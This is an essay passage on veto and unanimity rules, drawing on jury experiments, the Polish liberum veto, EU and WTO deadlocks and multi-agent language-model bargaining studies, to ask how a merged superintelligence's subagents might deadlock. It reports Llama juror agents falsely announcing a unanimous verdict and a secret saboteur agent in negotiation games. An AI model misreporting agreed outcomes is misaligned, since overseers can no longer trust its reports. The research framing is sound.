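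Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions with juries of three and six. Under unanimity, many jurors voted to convict when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as predicted. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what was predicted.

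Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake barely lowers their payoff. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote to acquit can free a defendant. The veto therefore protected innocent defendants better than the theory predicted, although jurors often didn't use it when their own evidence suggested they should.

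Members of a merged AI who wanted the same thing could avoid this problem by sharing all their evidence, since they would then have no reason to vote differently. Members with opposed goals might withhold or distort evidence to win a vote, so sharing would help less. A member with private doubts about an action might also let it pass, reasoning that the others must have good evidence for it.

### Small stakes and fixed rules

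A student who rejects an unfair offer usually loses only a few pounds or dollars, and may be willing to lose that much to refuse bad treatment. The subagents in a merged AI might care only about their goals and accept any offer that was better than waiting. Resentment would then cause no delays, though the subagents could still refuse offers to bargain for more.

The standard game also ends once members agree, so nobody has to fear that another member will later veto a return to the old policy. In *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, Baron, Bowen and Nunnari studied a setting closer to a permanent committee, in which each period's policy became the status quo for the next. They mainly compared groups that could talk publicly, privately or not at all. To test Dziuda and Loeper's argument, an experiment would also have to vary members' preferences between periods and compare unanimity with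 majority rule.

All players in the division games can see the size of the pot and what each offer is worth. Real committees often lack this information, so the experiments may underestimate how often human committees fail to agree. Merged AIs that could read each other's goals would be more like the laboratory players in this respect.

The players couldn't change the voting rule, so the experiments don't test the claim that a deadlocked committee will restructure itself. Agranov and Tergiman's groups came closest to changing the rule when they adopted a norm of equal splits, but each member kept a veto. A direct test would let groups that had lost money under unanimity vote on whether to switch to majority rule, and would require unanimous consent for the switch.

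## The record of parliaments and international bodies with vetoes

Parliaments and international bodies have operated under vetoes for decades, with far more at stake than in those experiments, which lasted an afternoon. Their members have sometimes changed the voting rule or found a way around it, while the players had to accept the rule the experimenters chose. The best-known cases are the old parliament of Poland-Lithuania, the European Union and the World Trade Organization.

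### The liberum veto

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth was a large state in eastern Europe whose nobles elected its king. Its parliament, the Sejm, normally met every two years for six weeks. All nobles counted as equals, so the Sejm passed laws only by unanimous agreement. From the middle of the 17th century, a single deputy could end a session by calling "I do not allow!"

This power, the liberum veto, blocked the proposal under debate and also cancelled every law the session had already passed. If the land committee worked this way, the forest member's objection to plan B would also cancel an agreement both members liked about another tract. One quarrel could therefore cause many missed agreements, and a deputy with a small grievance could threaten to cancel all of the session's laws.

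Historians usually credit Władysław Siciński with the first use of the liberum veto in the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, in 1652, during a Cossack uprising. He objected to extending the session past its six weeks, not to any particular law. Without the extension, the session expired and passed nothing.

About 150 sessions of the Polish-Lithuanian Sejm met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributed 32 of those failures to the liberum veto. In 1688 a session broke up before the deputies had even chosen a speaker. Kucharski's *„Seym ten bez początku zaczął się, bez końca kończy się”* describes the failure in 1698 of a session that the newly elected king Augustus II had called to pacify the country. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only the 1736 session passed any laws.

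Some deputies who broke up sessions were acting for great landowners, and others for foreign governments. *Między wolnością a kryzysem* (2021), a Polish study of the Sejm between 1697 and 1763, reports that Russia, Prussia, the Holy Roman Empire, France and to some extent Sweden interfered in its work. Russia and Prussia in particular wanted to keep their neighbour weak, and bribing a deputy was a cheap way to stop a reform.

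The unanimity rule made vetoes cheap to buy. Suppose a chamber has 200 deputies and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to sell their vote. The chance that at least one will sell is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Under majority rule, a foreign power would have to buy about half the chamber, but it could expect to find only two sellers. A merged AI with two members would give an outsider far fewer targets, but the outsider would still need to win over only one of them to stop the AI from acting.

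The nobles could lawfully get round the veto by forming a confederation, an association with a declared purpose, because a Sejm that met under a confederation decided by majority. They treated this as an emergency measure, and it risked civil war because opponents could form a rival confederation. When a session failed, local assemblies also got round the veto by taking the most necessary decisions themselves, according to *Liberum veto*, an article on the Lithuanian history site ldkistorija.lt.

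A confederated Sejm abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Supporters brought the vote forward to a date soon after Easter, when many opponents were still away, so not everyone who held the veto consented to ending it. The reform lasted about a year. Opponents formed a confederation with Russian backing, Russia invaded in 1792, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

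### Did the veto destroy the Commonwealth?

Many historians regard the veto as a major cause of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth's decline. Sessions of parliament that passed nothing couldn't raise taxes, and without taxes the state couldn't pay for an army. A 1717 settlement, made under Russian pressure, had limited the army to about 24,000 men. Prussia, with a much smaller population, had about 80,000 soldiers by 1740.

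Others think the veto mattered less. According to ldkistorija.lt, ending it earlier probably wouldn't have saved the state, partly because local assemblies might not have approved or carried out the Sejm's laws anyway. A lecture in Saylor Academy's *The Decline of Poland* argues that the causes textbooks usually give, including the veto, the elected monarchy and the greed of the great landowners, don't explain the decline.

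The dates also suggest that the unanimity rule alone does not explain the paralysis. Czapliński (1970), in *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research*, quotes a French general history that says the Sejm already worked by unanimity in the 16th century, long before the years of paralysis. *Między wolnością a kryzysem* dates the start of the crisis to before 1697 and finds that the Sejm still did part of its work under Augustus II. The formal requirement was much the same throughout, but there seem to have been changes in how willing deputies were to use it and in who was paying them.

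The partitions of Poland are poor evidence against the veto. The Sejm that approved the first partition, in 1773, met under a confederation so that no deputy could veto it. When the Sejm considered the second partition, in 1793, deputies surrounded by Russian troops refused to speak, and the speaker declared that their silence meant consent. The rule that a measure passes unless somebody objects did not protect these deputies, because they were afraid to object.

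Still, Russia and Prussia spent money and effort on preserving the veto. In 1768, when the Sejm restricted its use on tax questions, Russia made sure it survived for the main affairs of state. Both governments knew the Commonwealth well, and they evidently thought a Sejm without the veto would be harder to control. The veto probably didn't cause the partitions by itself, but it gave stronger neighbours an easy way to stop reforms that might have prevented them.

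### How much faster majorities decide in the European Union

The European Union provides better statistics because it passes some laws unanimously and others by majority vote. The European Commission, its executive, proposes laws, and the Council, made up of national ministers, decides on them. The treaty article behind a proposal determines whether the Council must be unanimous or needs only a qualified majority. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a qualified majority was about five-sevenths of the votes, with larger countries having more votes.

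*Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Schulz and König, 2000) begins with a simple model in which seven governments each want a different level of some policy, from 1 to 7. Under unanimity, they can't change a policy that lies between 1 and 7, because any move takes it further from what some government wants. If five votes are enough, only policies between 3 and 5 are stuck. In practice, governments can still change a stuck policy with side payments or package deals, but these take time to negotiate, so Schulz and König expected unanimity to slow decisions down.

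They tested this on 5,183 proposals for binding laws made between 1984 and 1994. They included proposals still waiting at the end of 1995, since leaving those out would make the Council look faster than it was. They estimated that proposals needing unanimity waited more than 4.8 times as long as those open to majority voting. One proposal to harmonise exemptions from sales tax took 3,626 days, almost ten years.

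The difference was mostly in the early months. Once a proposal had waited about 300 days, it was about equally likely to pass soon under either rule. Majority voting seems to have allowed the Council to settle uncontroversial business quickly but to have done little for proposals that had already been delayed for a long time.

*In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub, 1999) found that majority voting saved a great deal of time in the 1970s but very little after 1979, the year Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister and began threatening to obstruct decisions over Britain's budget payments. The study covered only directives, which set a goal that each country must write into its own law.

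| Study | Laws covered | Period | Time saved by majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golub | Directives | 1974–79 | 74% |
| Golub | Directives | After 1979 | 13% |
| Schulz and König | All binding laws | 1984–94 | 79% |

The two studies disagree about the 1980s partly because they cover different laws. Directives made up less than a fifth of the EU's laws, and most of the rest made narrow adjustments to existing rules. Schulz and König also objected that Golub hadn't allowed for differences between policy areas. Golub objected that an earlier version of their work didn't account for proposals whose voting rule changed while they were pending. A cautious reading is that majority voting speeds up routine decisions considerably but helps much less with important ones when a determined minority objects.

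European ministers who could have held a vote often chose not to. After a dispute with France in 1966, governments informally agreed to keep talking whenever a country declared a vital interest at stake. Golub's figures suggest that the agreement did less to stop majority voting in the 1970s than most historians had assumed, but he also saw signs of a "veto culture" returning after 1993. *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day* describes a norm of persuading minorities to accept the majority's position. A body with a formal majority rule can therefore still behave somewhat like a unanimous committee.

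Golub's study also tested whether larger groups decide more slowly. Greece joined in 1981 and Spain and Portugal in 1986, so proposals under unanimity then needed the consent of more governments. Decisions didn't become measurably slower. Golub's explanation is that new countries had to accept the existing laws before they could join, so the governments admitted already agreed with the existing members on a good deal. Giving more power to the European Parliament did slow decisions, because it made the Parliament what König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, calls an additional veto player.

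### Giving up a veto by agreement

EU governments have repeatedly agreed, unanimously, to give up some of their vetoes. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, extended majority voting to much of the legislation for a single market. Every government stood to gain from that market, and none knew exactly which later votes it would lose. The restructuring claim is most plausible under these conditions. The Act also gave the European Parliament more power, which helps explain why Golub found no overall gain in speed.

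Foreign policy has been much harder. It still requires unanimity, and Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 until he lost power in April 2026, often used the veto to win concessions. According to Mediafax's *Adio, Veto! România și alte 10 state vor o revoluție*, he blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine early in 2026 because of an unrelated dispute about an oil pipeline, even though EU leaders had already approved the loan.

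The EU treaties already allow "constructive abstention", in which a government lets the others go ahead with a decision but doesn't have to apply it. Cyprus did this in 2008, when the EU sent a mission to Kosovo. But the political analyst Petar Tanev said in The Insider's *Ряд стран ЕС потребовали отказаться от права вето при принятии решений* that governments hardly ever use this option. A government that wants concessions on something else would lose its bargaining power by abstaining.

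The treaties also contain "passerelle" clauses, which allow national leaders to move a subject from unanimity to majority voting without writing a new treaty. Using them requires unanimity, and for many subjects outside foreign policy, any national parliament can also block the change. The foreign policy clause doesn't cover defence.

In September 2026, eleven of the 27 governments, including France and Germany, asked the EU in a joint letter to explore these clauses. They also proposed that governments abstain more often and stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes, as Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* reports. A government that still wanted to block a move to majority voting would have to give vital reasons. None of the Baltic states signed. Small countries tend to see the veto as their last defence against larger ones, and if even one refuses,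 the rule stays. Tanev expected blocking to become more politically damaging before the procedure itself changed.

Deadlocks may also end sooner in the EU than in a merged AI, because national leaders are replaced. Orbán lost an election, and Thatcher eventually left office. A subagent with a fixed goal would have no successor with different views.

### Keeping Russia's reserves frozen

Governments that can't abolish a veto may be able to reach the same decision by another route. In 2022 the EU froze the Russian central bank's assets in Europe, worth about €210 billion. The freeze was a foreign policy measure, so all 27 governments had to agree to renew it every six months. They had always agreed, but any one of them could have ended the freeze by refusing.

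On 12 December 2025, the Council of the EU moved the freeze to a different legal basis, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers severe economic difficulties and requires only a qualified majority. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) therefore argues at length that releasing the money would harm Europe's economy, for example by helping Russia pay for sabotage and a longer war. SIEPS, a Swedish research institute, notes in *Article 122 TFEU* that the vote came only nine days after the Commission's proposal.

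Before the change, the freeze lapsed unless every government voted to continue it. Now it continues until a qualified majority votes to end it, on a proposal from the Commission. Hungary, which could once have released the money alone, would now need to persuade most of the other governments.

This route avoided the veto but also removed other safeguards. The European Parliament has no vote on measures under Article 122, and national parliaments had little time to examine this one. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that the decision shouldn't become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze remains a foreign policy measure and that the Council exceeded its powers.

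Russia's central bank filed its own challenge in the EU's General Court on 27 February 2026 (The Insider, *Russia’s central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg*). In October the court allowed twelve member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to join the case, according to РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026). The assets were still frozen in early December, according to Camer.be's *Avoirs russes*, and the Commission's first yearly review of the measure is due by the end of 2026.

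SIEPS had warned that an outvoted country might retaliate by vetoing everything that still needed unanimity. Orbán blocked the €90 billion loan soon afterwards, but reportedly because of the pipeline, so this is weak evidence of retaliation. The EU approved the loan in April, with an opt-out for Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic.

A similar dispute was unresolved in late November 2026. At a summit in Brussels, 24 of the 27 governments supported a further loan of €45 billion to Ukraine. The loan itself didn't need unanimity, but the guarantee behind it did (The Straits Times, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, 2026). Germany also refused to approve the EU's next seven-year budget unless all 27 countries took part in the loan. The summit ended without agreement on either, and the leaders planned to try again in December.

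Opting out is also harder when the members can't divide the decision. Bulgaria offered to support only the civilian part of the new loan, but the EU would borrow the money as a single sum. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, compared this to a firing squad in which some soldiers get blanks and nobody knows who fired the live round (The Kyiv Independent, *Why Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary, and Slovakia are complicating the latest EU push*). The subagents of a merged AI might often have this problem, because the AI would usually act as a whole.

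### The World Trade Organization's missing judges

The World Trade Organization sets rules for trade among its 166 members and settles disputes about those rules. A panel hears each dispute first, and either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges for each case. The members appoint the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, meaning that no member present formally objects.

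From 2017, the United States objected to every appointment to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. In December 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges ended, so the body could no longer hear new cases. The last judge left a year later. By 2025, 130 members supported a proposal to start filling the seats, but the United States had blocked it more than 80 times.

American governments of both parties complained that judges on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had created obligations the members never agreed to, and treated their own earlier rulings as binding. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a set of principles to meet these complaints, and the United States rejected them. Other members couldn't easily tell whether the United States was holding out for better terms or preferred to have no Appellate Body. Side payments or concessions might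 have ended the deadlock in the first case, but probably not in the second.

The blockade of appointments also gave losing governments back much of the veto they had given up in 1995. Under the agreement that preceded the WTO, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. The WTO's founders reversed the default, so that a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. But a ruling can't take effect during an appeal, and the appeals body now has no judges, so a losing government can suspend a case indefinitely by appealing. Lawyers call this "appealing into the void", and it has happened in more than 20 cases.

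The founders of a merged AI could make the same mistake by letting agreed plans run automatically but requiring unanimous consent to repair or replace the parts that carry them out. A member could then stop the plans by waiting for a part to break and vetoing its repair or replacement.

Some trade lawyers argued that the other members could appoint judges by majority vote. The members didn't try this, probably because they wanted to keep the United States in the organisation and valued their own vetoes. Instead, the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement in 2020. It uses an existing WTO rule that lets two governments send their dispute to arbitrators if both agree, so no other member can block it. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025.

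The arrangement has worked on a small scale. Its arbitrators issued their first decision in 2022, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen chips, and another in 2025, in a dispute between the EU and China over patents. But it covers only disputes between WTO members that have joined, and neither the United States nor India has.

Governments could build this substitute because each controls its own trade policy. Members of a merged AI could do something similar only if each controlled some resources of its own. If every action needed everyone's consent, a majority would have no resources it could use to build a substitute.

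### Which vetoes leave a record

People remember the Sejm because the state it governed disappeared. NATO has also decided by consensus since 1949, and few people cite it as an example of paralysis, apart from episodes such as the long delay over Sweden's membership. A list of famous deadlocks would make unanimity look worse than it is, because it would leave out the cases where members reached agreement.

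Counting blocked proposals is an incomplete measure of deadlock, because many never come to a vote. In the EU, the Council can reject a proposal by never deciding on it. Of the 1,262 directives in Golub's data proposed between 1974 and 1995, the Commission had withdrawn 121 by the end of 1996, and 135 were still awaiting a decision. These figures don't show how many would have passed under another voting rule, and they leave out proposals the Commission never made because it expected a veto.

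Some of the blocked proposals were presumably bad. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) found that EU proposals open to majority voting had a higher adoption rate than those that needed unanimity, but that is an improvement only if the extra laws are worth having. The dispute over frozen Russian assets shows how hard this is to judge. Belgium opposed plans to use the money itself, most of which is held at Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels. Euroclear's chief executive said that handing over the assets without the matching debts would bankrupt the company, according to Camer.be. If Belgium was right, its resistance prevented a financial disaster, but adoption rates don't show that benefit.

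Comparisons between voting rules can also mislead because governments choose the rule to suit the subject. They tend to keep their vetoes over taxes and foreign policy, where they disagree most and have most to lose. Suppose easy decisions take 100 days and hard ones take 400, whatever the voting rule. If 80% of decisions under unanimity are hard, compared with 20% under majority rule, the average decision will take 340 days under unanimity and 160 days under majority rule, even though the rule causes none of the difference.

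Schulz and König reduced this problem by comparing proposals within the same broad policy areas, but proposals in the same area can still differ in difficulty. The best test would be to change the voting rule for one subject and leave everything else the same. The Single European Act came close to this, but it also strengthened the Parliament.

The same bias would arise with merged AIs, since AIs that agreed and trusted each other would have little need for vetoes. Some of a committee's deadlocks would come from the conflict that led its founders to choose vetoes, and abolishing the vetoes would not remove that conflict.

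## Experiments with committees of language models

Unlike researchers who study governments, an experimenter using language models can put the same members and the same conflict under different voting rules, and can read every payoff, proposal and vote. These comparisons and records often show why a committee failed to act.

### One offer and three votes

Ali's bargaining games are the closest test so far of a committee with vetoes. One language model played all three representatives, one of whom chose the only plan that went to a vote. If the plan failed, nobody could make a second offer, and every group received its fallback payoff.

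GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had eight plans, exactly one of which would leave every group better off than the fallback. The proposer made an opening offer, and the other two representatives replied with counteroffers. Two copies of the proposer then each made a final offer, one after seeing only which plans the others had named and the other after also seeing their messages. Each final offer went to a separate vote. Ali ran each game under majority rule and under unanimity.

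Qwen3-Next-80B then played 60 simpler games, all under unanimity, with four plans in each. One was the fallback, one gave the proposer's group the most but made another group lose points, and two benefited everyone. The representative of the group that could lose points first made a public request, which in all 60 games was for a plan that benefited everyone. Two copies of the proposer then each made an offer. Both received the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received a count of the groups each plan would benefit.

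| Model | Rule | Votes held | Passed, all groups gained | Passed, one group lost | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Majority | 24 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Unanimity | 24 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Unanimity, no counts | 60 | 6 | 0 | 54 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Unanimity, with counts | 60 | 31 | 0 | 29 |

The GPT-4.1 committee acted 15 times under majority rule and only twice under unanimity, but this is not strong evidence that vetoes cause inaction. All 15 majority decisions took points from one group, although a plan that helped all three groups was available every time. Under unanimity, the proposer offered that plan in two of 24 cases, and it passed both times. A proposer that picked plans at random would have offered it about three times. None of the other representatives' 24 counteroffers named it. In six further games where the groups' interests aligned, the committee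 always adopted the best plan under either rule.

Ali also replayed the 12 unanimous games up to the final offer. GPT-4.1 offered the compromise in one of them with its usual instructions, and in nine when Ali gave it the number of groups each plan helped and told it to assume that representatives vote for gains and against losses.

The cause of the inaction is clearer in the Qwen games. Voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. Each of the other 83 offers would have hurt one group, and that group's representative voted no. All 83 failures were missed agreements, because the menu included two plans that would have helped everyone. The veto worked as intended. The inaction came from the proposer choosing plans that would have hurt another group, which left its own group with the fallback too. If two votes had been enough, most of those 83 offers would presumably have passed at one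 group's expense.

The counts raised the share of games ending in a mutual gain by 42 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5), although they only summarised payoffs the proposer could already see. In a screening test, the same model had voted correctly in all 12 cases where its vote was decisive, but as a proposer it usually failed to allow for how the others would vote. Even with the counts, it did about as well as a random choice between the four plans, which would have found a mutual gain half the time. A proposer that always put the requested plan to a vote would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games.

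A superintelligence would almost certainly foresee that a member will veto a plan that makes that member worse off, so it should avoid most of the missed agreements in these games. Its members would still veto the harmful plans. But even very able members might miss agreements if they reject a good plan in the hope of a better one. Voters in Ali's games had nothing to gain by doing this, because each game had only one final offer.

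### Agreeing on a favourite

Unanimity looks worse in an older experiment, partly because its rule was stricter than a veto. In *RoundTable*, Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024) had three copies of GPT-4o mini divide 100 units of each of three goods. Each agent valued all the goods but had a different favourite. In each of ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, proposed divisions, and voted for either one of the new proposals or the division already in force.

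Under unanimity, the groups kept the old division in 93% of rounds, compared with 71% under majority rule. After ten rounds, their total utility averaged 48% of the maximum under unanimity and 80% under majority rule. But unanimity was fairer, since the worst-off agent had 88% of the best-off agent's utility, compared with 64% under majority rule.

Under this experiment's utility formula, splitting every good equally would have achieved about 63% of the maximum. The groups that had to agree unanimously averaged less than that, which suggests that many of them agreed on little or nothing.

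A proposal passed under unanimity only if all three agents chose it as their favourite. So an agent that liked another's proposal, but liked its own slightly better, blocked both. Under a veto rule, the agent would only have to decide whether it objected to a proposal. If plans A and E were both proposed, the land committee would adopt neither under the RoundTable rule, because each member would vote for its favourite.

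Talking didn't help the agents much. Over the ten rounds, their messages grew 84% longer and increasingly repetitive, whereas human groups in the laboratory used conversation to settle quickly on equal splits.

### Stalling with nothing at stake

Language models can fail to agree even when they have no stake in the outcome, as in the number game that Berdoz and colleagues ran. Each agent started with a random number, saw all the others' proposals and had up to 50 rounds. Two-thirds of the agents could end a run, but it succeeded only if every agent then held the same number and that number was one of the starting numbers. A single agent with a different number could therefore make the run fail, but it couldn't stop the others from ending it.

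Only 41.6% of runs succeeded, because so many timed out. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. When the prompt warned of possible saboteurs, although there were none, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without the warning.

The agents would have agreed in the second round if they had all followed a simple rule, such as switching to the lowest number proposed in the first. But they had no shared rule for choosing among equally good options, much as the pizza committee had no way to choose between two pizzas it didn't yet have.

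The consensus filter in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, published three months later, is a rule of this kind. A program removed a fixed number of the highest and lowest numbers before each agent saw what the others had sent. The agents ran on a still smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the tests included saboteurs that pushed towards the extremes, but the filter also raised the success rate from 60% to 100% in ten trials without them. In those trials it removed six numbers from each end, so each agent saw only a few from the middle.

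A merged superintelligence could use a similar rule for decisions its members don't care about. The rule would be much less useful for contested decisions, because it discards extreme positions, which may be the ones members use their vetoes to defend. In a committee of two, removing the highest and lowest positions would leave nothing.

### Negotiations that end without a deal

Members who have time to bargain can also fail to agree because they hold out. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents negotiate regulations, such as limits on bank trading or the order of power cuts in an emergency. Each negotiation lasted up to 15 turns. On each turn, one agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. An authority would decide anything the agents left unresolved.

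When the agents kept no running notes on the bargaining, 314 of 315 negotiations ended with the authority deciding. All 135 runs with the models' reasoning modes switched on also ended without agreement. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counterproposal on every turn. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning softened its position in 93% of the power-cut negotiations but never reached an agreement.

In another version, each agent kept a private notebook and updated it every turn with its own concessions, the others' concessions and the issues still open. The agents reached agreement in 141 of these 180 runs. Giving them a ready-made summary of concessions didn't help, and neither did notebooks about other things. Andric suggests that writing the notes helped agents notice when a deal was close, but the experiment doesn't establish how the notebooks helped.

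A program classified a run of these negotiations as a compromise if at least two parties kept making concessions near the end; the parties didn't vote. They had no numerical payoffs, so we can't tell whether a deal would have been better for them than the authority's decision. Andric argues that holding out wasn't the only sensible strategy, because simple scripted agents that conceded as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. This shows that agreement was possible, but not that every party would have gained from it. Scripted agents that conceded only after someone else had done so never reached agreement, because each waited for another to move first.

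Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, gave their agents payoffs, which makes the failures easier to interpret. Five agents negotiated over projects with five issues and four options per issue, or 1,024 possible deals. Each agent had private scores for the options and a minimum total score it should accept. The agents had up to 15 rounds to reach a deal, which needed four of the five votes.

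One of the five agents secretly wanted no deal. Whenever that agent voted no, a deal needed the votes of all four honest agents, so each of them effectively had a veto. Every game had at least one possible deal that met the minimums of all four.

In the main set of games, groups of Grok 4.1 Fast agents with reasoning reached agreement 41.5% of the time, and groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 47% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 94.5% and GPT-5.4 Mini 95.5%. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 Mini reached 99.5%, but its agents often accepted deals worth less to them than no deal, even though they could have vetoed them.

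In Ali's games with Qwen, voters approved every plan that helped all the groups, but in these negotiations, when an honest Grok or Gemini agent proposed a deal that met all four honest agents' minimums, it passed only about one time in ten. Two of the honest agents had instructions to bargain hard. They rejected 81% of the proposals that met their own minimum when Grok played them, and 72% when Gemini did. One agent turned down an acceptable deal in round 8 because it thought it was too early to settle. Others voted against acceptable deals because they expected the deals to fail anyway, which helped make them fail. When the groups did agree, they took more than 12 rounds on average.

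In a different set of games, where only one agent was told to bargain hard, Gemini's groups agreed 36.5% of the time and Grok's 45.5%, so that instruction is probably not the whole explanation.

After every game, Sarker and colleagues also had agents score how much they trusted each other. The agents could usually identify the saboteur within a few games, but the scores alone didn't significantly increase agreement. When the agents also had instructions on how to use the scores, Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points.

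A merged AI with permanent members would be more like these negotiations than Ali's games in that its members would nearly always have another chance to make an offer. They might therefore have good reasons to reject an acceptable deal. But delay did not hurt Sarker's agents until the last round, whereas a real committee may lose something every day it delays.

### Waiting in a circle

Computer scientists use "deadlock" for a different problem, which can arise without a vote or conflicting goals. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on a classic example. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same time, each waits for a neighbour to release the other fork.

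When the agents acted simultaneously and couldn't communicate, the failure rate ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that moved at random failed in 13% of games. Three rounds of messages before each move cut Gemini's failure rate to zero, but one round only reduced it to 87%. Telling even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to take the left one first also worked. When the agents took turns, Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of games, apparently because it kept waiting until time ran out.

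A merged AI could get stuck in this way if its members controlled separate resources. Suppose the telescope member holds the only crane and is waiting for the truck, while the forest member holds the truck and is waiting for the crane. A rule about which machine to claim first would prevent this deadlock without requiring either member to give up anything it wants. The same rule wouldn't persuade the forest member to accept telescopes almost everywhere, because that plan would still leave it worse off.

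### Agreeable problem-solvers and stubborn jurors

Some earlier experiments compared voting rules in groups whose members' only goal was to answer correctly. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) had groups of Llama 3 agents discuss exam questions until enough of them agreed. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the smaller model scored 54.2% under unanimity and 53.2% under majority rule. The larger model scored 72.2% under unanimity and 74.0% under majority rule.

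Requiring unanimity slowed these groups only a little. With the smaller model, 59.5% of the MMLU discussions finished in the first round under unanimity, compared with 80% under majority rule, and fewer than 3% lasted until the fifth round. Both models are now very old, but the experiment suggests that a unanimity rule causes little delay when the agents readily agree. Kaesberg also noticed that agents tended to go along with one another, so their unanimity was weak evidence that an answer was right.

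*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) tested juries of twelve agents playing the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, who had to reach a unanimous verdict. Of 18 juries, 17 failed to reach one. Juries of GPT-4o agents changed about one vote per run on average. Llama-4-Scout juries changed more votes, especially when told to keep an open mind, and produced the only verdict, an acquittal.

Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback, but the experiment compared only two models, which differ in many other ways. The prompts probably account for much of the rigidity. They gave each juror a personality, such as a bully certain of the defendant's guilt, and in most runs a starting verdict. Removing the starting verdicts led to the only acquittal, but the other five juries without them still failed to agree.

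Some Llama jurors falsely announced that the jury was unanimous and wrote an ending to the story. A committee of such agents would need a separate program to count the votes, because its members could misreport what they had agreed.

Waiting for every member also slows a committee down when some members take much longer than others. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed three models on competition mathematics. The slowest averaged 371 seconds per round and the fastest about 6. A system that stopped once enough agents had settled on an answer was between 1.2 and 20 times faster than existing methods, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5%. This shortcut wouldn't be safe for a committee whose members have opposed goals, because a member it didn't wait for might have a reason to object.

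### From prompted agents to parts of one machine

Many of these experiments used small or old models, much weaker than the best current systems. Greater ability helped in some of them. Qwen3-14B agreed on a number far more often than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached deals in nearly all of Sarker's negotiations and rarely accepted one below its minimum. But reasoning modes didn't help Andric's negotiators, while a few rounds of messages helped Gemini's philosophers with the same model. Procedure can therefore matter as much as ability. A superintelligence should easily avoid errors such as miscounting its supporters, but it might still hold out when it expects a better offer.

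The agents' goals also came from prompts. A representative told to maximise its group's payoff has that goal for one conversation, alongside the habits it learned in training. Those habits might make it too agreeable, as when agents accepted deals below their minimum, or make it play an assigned character too rigidly. A subagent built to pursue one goal permanently might have neither problem. Most of the experiments also used copies of a single model for every committee member, whereas the subagents of a merged AI would come from rivals that might reason quite differently.

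None of the agents in the veto experiments could change the voting rule, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a deadlocked committee would restructure itself. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) comes somewhat closer to testing this. Five agents shared a fishery and could write laws as short computer programs, then vote on them. The laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or expel a member. When fish were abundant, being able to make laws raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. When there weren't enough fish to support everyone, the advantage disappeared. None of these laws dealt with how many votes a law needed. Expelling a member could end a deadlock under majority rule, but under unanimity the member would presumably veto its own expulsion.

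The agents in all these experiments were separate and communicated mostly through text. Sarker's agents, for example, had to search for a deal without knowing the minimum each of the others would accept. The parts of one machine wouldn't have this problem if they could read each other's goals.

Finally, the language models usually entered these games with little or no practice. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* studied much simpler learning programs, which played in pairs for two million rounds and took turns making modest or demanding proposals. Each program could veto the other's proposals, and both learned from their payoffs. They agreed often, but in many pairs at least one program could have gained by departing from the rule it had learned. A merged AI with long experience of vetoes among its members might therefore stall much less than these groups of language models, but some of its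 agreements could fail once a member noticed that it could gain by deviating.

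## Scenarios of a merged superintelligence: does deadlock cost it the competition?
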